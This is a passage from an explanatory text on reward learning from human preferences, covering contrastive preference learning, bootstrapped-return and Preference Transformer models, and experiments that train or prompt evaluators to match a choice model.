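*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) removes the need to calculate regret by learning a policy directly from regret-based choices, without fitting a reward function or a state value.

They start from a slightly different definition of optimal behaviour, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied. A number α sets the size of the bonus. For the best policy π* under this definition,

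$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The probability of an action therefore reveals its advantage. Replacing the advantages in the regret model with these logarithms gives

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \text{logistic}\left( \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a^1_t \mid s^1_t) - \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a^2_t \mid s^2_t) \right)$$

A segment scores highly if the policy would probably have taken the same actions. Training uses the same loss as before to adjust the policy until this formula predicts the evaluator's choices.

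Suppose an evaluator who judges by regret compares single moves from A2. With α at 1, a policy that goes north 66% of the time, west 24%, south 9% and east 1% fits her answers. The formula then predicts that she prefers north to south 88% of the time and north to east 98% of the time, as the regret model does. With α at 0.1, the policy that fits the same answers goes north more than 99.99% of the time.

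The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the learner can't add a constant to every score, and no constant is left undetermined. The method never adds up estimates over time to train a policy, so it also avoids the profitable loops that appeared when a learner wrongly treated estimated advantages as rewards.

Hejna and colleagues prove that their method learns the optimal policy from unlimited regret-based choices. They also prove that with any amount of data the learned policy is optimal for some reward function, though that function can be the wrong one. Direct preference optimisation, which is used to train language models, is a special case of their method in which each segment is one step long and both segments start in the same state.

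The bonus for variety makes the formula differ slightly from the regret model, and the difference is smaller when α is smaller. On A1, going north and going east are equally good, so a policy that treats them alike gives each a probability of at most one half. On A2, only north is best, so its probability can be close to 1. If an evaluator compares a move north from A1 with a move north from A2, both have zero regret, so under the regret model she has no preference. But the formula predicts that she chooses the move from A2 67% of the time if α is 1 and 52% if α is 0.1.

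Limited data cause a larger problem, because a comparison fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the moves it contains. Suppose the evaluator has compared only north and east from A2. A policy that goes north 66% of the time and east 1.2% fits her answers exactly as well as one that goes north 6.6% of the time and east 0.12%. The second policy chooses unjudged moves 93% of the time.

Hejna and colleagues deal with this by multiplying the score of the rejected segment by a number between 0 and 1, which makes the fitted formula a deliberate departure from the regret model. With a multiplier of 0.5 and α at 1, the loss for an answer in favour of north is 0.15 under the first policy and 0.42 under the second, so training now favours moves that appear in the data.

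They tested the method on six tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer. The segments came from policies that succeeded about half the time, and a program labeled them by estimated regret. When the learner had the robot's exact state and each segment appeared in only one comparison, the method beat earlier ones on five of the six tasks. When it had only camera images and many comparisons per segment, it beat the main alternative on four tasks and tied on a fifth. With images and few comparisons, the two were about equal on most tasks. The method trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5, with 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million.

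The main alternative, P-IQL, fits a reward function under the partial-return model and then trains a policy on it. Using the wrong choice model did little harm here. Because the labels followed regret, the learned reward approximated the optimal advantage, which is a good reward to train on. Hejna and colleagues say this should have helped P-IQL. The experiment therefore supports learning the policy directly as a simpler way to train, but it doesn't show that people judge by regret.

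The method needs a stated discount factor that matches the evaluator's, and long segments use a lot of memory. It also assumes that the evaluator recognises the best behaviour. Two methods from 2026, SP3O and the framework by Kim, Cho and colleagues, relax this assumption.

### Fitting rewards and expectations together

As in the treasure example, a learner that assumes bootstrapped return fits a reward function r̂ and the evaluator's expectations V̂ together, then trains the policy on r̂ alone. It doesn't need optimal values or policies prepared in advance.

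Marklund and Van Roy claim that this also works if evaluators judge by partial return. Partial return is bootstrapped return with an expectation of 0 in every state, so the learner can fit their answers with the true rewards and a V̂ of 0.

The claim depends on which segments the evaluator compares. Suppose she judges by partial return and compares only single moves from A2. She prefers going north to entering the mud 98% of the time. The learner can fit this preference with a loss of 5 points for entering the mud and 1 point for going north, or equally well with a loss of 1 point for each move and an expectation that is 4 points lower on the mud tile. If it uses the second fit and then discards the expectations, the robot has no reason to avoid the mud.

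Comparing two segments that end on the same tile settles the question. If one goes from A2 to A3 to B3 and the other from A2 to the mud to B3, her preference for the clean route must come from the rewards.

Such pairs are hard to find for language models, because two different responses to a prompt leave the conversation with different text and therefore in different states. From comparisons of single responses, we can then learn only the sum of reward and expectation for each response, so adding the extra function doesn't help.

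In tasks where segments do meet, joint fitting has an advantage that matters for the delivery data. Suppose an evaluator gives the end value full weight and subtracts half the start value, roughly as people did there. When outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, the learner can fit her answers perfectly with

$$\hat r = r + \tfrac{1}{2}V^*(s') - \tfrac{1}{2}V^*(s), \qquad \hat V = \tfrac{1}{2}V^*$$

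The learned reward differs from the true one only by potential-based shaping, so it has the same optimal policies. Under the learned reward, a van six moves from a destination worth 50 points earns −0.5 for a move forward and −1.5 for a move back. Driving back and forth therefore loses 2 points, as it does under the true reward. A learner that assumed partial return would give the same loop a positive total reward.

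The same calculation works for any other weights on the start and end values. For an evaluator who subtracts the full start value, as in regret, V̂ is 0 and r̂ is the optimal advantage. This model therefore covers the widest range of evaluators of any model with a fixed formula.

Bootstrapped return still needs segments that end early to determine the added constant. It also requires fitting an extra function, which may take more answers. Its support so far is theoretical, apart from the simulation with two artificial evaluators. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* leaves it to future work.

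### Weighting moments and remembering the past

The models above all add up the steps of a segment with fixed weights. The Preference Transformer, which Changyeon Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets a neural network learn how much each moment counts. It also lets the reward at each moment depend on everything that has happened in the segment up to then:

$$\text{score}(\sigma) = \sum_t w_t(\sigma)\, \hat r(s_0,a_0,\ldots,s_t,a_t)$$

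The network can fit an evaluator who follows the peak-and-end pattern by learning to give the last step more weight. It can also represent an evaluator who wants a delivery van to split its time between two districts, because the reward for entering a district can depend on where the van has been.

The drawback of this flexibility is that if an evaluator mistakenly underrates a long stretch of mild discomfort, a model with free weights learns the mistake along with her goals. The score also has no separate term for what she expects to happen after the segment, so if she prefers a segment because of where it leads, the network may include that expectation in the learned reward.

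Hejna and colleagues compared the Preference Transformer with their own method and with P-IQL on human answers about two simulated walking robots. The "expert" datasets had 100 answers each and the "replay" datasets had 500. The table gives benchmark scores, where higher is better:

| Dataset | P-IQL (partial return) | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
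| Walker, replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Because they had so few answers, Hejna and colleagues first trained a separate model to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer, then used its predictions to label many more pairs for their method.

No method was best on every dataset. The regret-based method was far ahead on one and far behind on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the answers in the second dataset didn't follow regret, because the dataset's creators told them that a single person had labeled it by rules planned in advance. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result. If it is right, the result shows how much worse a method built on one choice model can perform when people's answers don't follow that model.

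### Showing people the score

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* instead keeps the choice model and changes how people answer. It argues that any formula will miss some differences between individuals, and that even a perfect description of human judgement might be harder to learn from than a simpler model that people could be asked to follow.

The experiments mostly use the delivery game, in which participants first learn the rewards. The researchers know the partial return and regret of every segment. In the first experiment, everyone answered "Which shows better behavior?" One group of 39 people saw each segment's partial return, labeled as its score. Another group of 43 saw each segment's regret, labeled as its opportunity cost, meaning the money lost by not taking the best route. Neither group was told to use the numbers. A control group of 42 saw only the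 two paths.

The table gives the results for this experiment and the later ones. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the target model without noise. The last column compares the two groups by how often policies learned from their answers, using the target model, were near-optimal.

| What changed | Target model | Accuracy, control group | Accuracy, influenced group | Learned policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
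| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
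| Question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| Question, random tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

Showing numbers on the screen had a large effect, but the groups also judged different pairs. About 46% of the partial-return group's answers were about pairs in which one segment ends early, compared with 41% for the regret group and only 21% for the control group. Such pairs may be easier to predict, and they help a learner that assumes partial return, so some of the improvement could come from the difference in pairs. The later experiments don't have this problem, because their groups judged the same pairs.

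Nobody could use this method in practice, because displaying the right numbers requires already knowing the reward function. But the experiment shows that people will use such numbers when they have them.

### Training people to follow a model

Training people doesn't require the true reward for the task they will judge. In the second experiment, ten people learned to judge by partial return, ten learned to judge by regret, and ten formed a control group.

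In training, participants went through the calculation and then judged three sets of six practice pairs. They judged the first set as they liked. After an explanation of the rule and a worked example, they judged the second set and received feedback. Before the last set, they also learned which considerations to ignore. The partial-return group, for instance, learned to ignore whether a path might lead to a higher score later.

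Participants in the regret group only had to find the path with the "biggest possible final score", not calculate regret itself, because both segments in a pair started on the same tile and the start value cancelled. The question during the main task also used the words each group had learned, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the training and the new question.

Each person judged 50 pairs, and both groups' answers moved significantly towards their target. Accuracy rose by 22 percentage points for partial return but only 7 for regret, partly because the control group's answers already followed regret fairly well. The significance tests overstate the certainty because they treat the answers as independent, although only ten people gave them.

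The groups also differed in who stayed in the study. The researchers excluded 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Learning to calculate the best possible result may also have taught people how the game works. That would be useful, but it would make the effect on how they judge harder to isolate.

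A third experiment tested whether the training carries over to a task with a different reward function, as it would have to in practice. New participants trained on the delivery game and then judged paths of a spaceship travelling to Earth. The ship lost 5 points for an ordinary move and 15 for a move through an asteroid field.

Training for partial return carried over to the second game, raising accuracy from 60% to 86%. Training for regret had no effect on accuracy. The regret group found it harder to focus, rating the difficulty 2.4 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.2 in the partial-return group. They also rated their ability to work out the required number lower, at 4.6 compared with 6.0. The researchers conclude that learning regret and then a second game was too tiring. They suggest teaching people to judge decisions by quick intuition instead of calculation, but they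 haven't tested this.

Regret predicted the answers of the uninfluenced control groups better than partial return did in all four experiments that measured both. In the training experiment the gap was 15 percentage points, although most of its segments contained random moves and weren't chosen to make the models disagree. The original delivery result therefore doesn't depend entirely on the researchers' choice of pairs. But most of these pairs shared a start state, so they can't distinguish regret from bootstrapped return with correct expectations. Knox is also an author of these experiments, of the original regret model and of contrastive preference learning, so independent replications would be valuable.

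### Changing only the question

Rewording a question takes much less effort than training. In the fourth experiment, nine people per group judged the same pairs of delivery segments. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The question about immediate outcomes moved answers towards partial return, and accuracy rose from 55% to 65%. The question about decisions had no clear effect. Loss improved slightly but not significantly (p = 0.69), and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. People may already have understood the neutral question as one about good decisions.

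Wording might matter more when a good decision can turn out badly by chance. The last experiment therefore used the version of the game with random tunnels. Entering a tunnel is a good decision far from the destination, where the van has little to lose, and a bad one close to it. Three groups of ten people each answered a different question: the neutral one, the one about decision-making, or "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The last wording was meant to draw attention to where the van ends up, which also affects the change in expected return.

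Neither new question moved answers significantly towards its target. Instead, the question about starting with a path moved them significantly towards regret. The researchers had chosen the wordings in the fourth experiment by proposing candidates and voting on them, and this result suggests that researchers need to test a question on people rather than rely on their intuitions about it.

### When better answers give a worse policy

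Training people to judge segments by partial return made their answers fit the model much better, but the policies learned from those answers were poor. The undetermined constant is probably the cause, because only 72 of the 500 pairs in this experiment contained a segment that ended early.

The researchers tested this by adding 50 artificially labeled pairs in which one van reaches the destination early. With these pairs, policies were near-optimal more often at every dataset size. A real learner wouldn't have the extra labels, which came from the true reward, but the result still supports the explanation. People can follow a choice model closely without providing the comparisons needed to learn the reward.

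The opposite also happened. Training for regret didn't make answers about the spaceship fit the regret model better, but the learned policies still improved. With ten people per group, this may be chance.

A learner that assumed partial return did well with answers from people trained to judge by regret. The researchers haven't checked the function it learned, but they suggest it is the optimal advantage, as Knox and colleagues' theory predicts. If they are right, a developer who isn't sure which model to fit would be safer training people to judge by regret, at least when people can practise on the same task.

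### Should people adapt to the algorithm?

One objection to training evaluators to answer as an algorithm's choice model predicts is that it seems to reverse the purpose of reward learning, which is to fit machines to people. It could also replace the evaluators' judgement with the designer's.

The researchers reply that they change only how people express their goals, by training them to report a particular fact about each segment. The rewards stay the same. A comparison is useful if the learning algorithm interprets it as an answer to the question the evaluator was answering.

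This reply works when the evaluator and the learner use the same rule. An evaluator trained to judge clips by partial return should prefer the car that is about to crash to the car that escapes with a scrape. Her answer looks absurd if taken as a judgement of driving, but it correctly reports the rewards so far. It does no harm if the learner interprets it as a report of those rewards and other clips show the crash.

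The experiments can't show that people's own goals stay the same, because the researchers assigned the goal and its prices. Someone who practises ignoring later consequences might begin to care less about them or stop noticing them. People also often disagreed with the rule for partial return. On a scale from 1 for "always disagreed" to 7 for "always agreed", they rated it 4.2 on the delivery game and 4.8 on the spaceship task, compared with 6.3 and 6.6 for the regret rule. People who doubt a rule may stop following it when nobody is checking, and the learner would then misinterpret their answers.

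But collecting answers without trying to influence people isn't neutral either. The researchers cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system. Christiano and colleagues' evaluators also had detailed instructions about what to ignore. Every project has to ask some question, so it is better to choose one whose meaning the learner can represent. Training people to judge regret is easier to defend than training them to judge partial return, because it asks for a judgement they mostly agree with, but it relies on them being able to make that judgement well.

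A project could also ask people to compare both outcomes and decisions, as the researchers suggest. People comparing outcomes can say that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while people comparing decisions can say that buying the ticket was a mistake. A learner could then fit a single reward function to both sets of answers, using partial return as the score for answers about outcomes and regret as the score for answers about decisions. The researchers leave this to future work.
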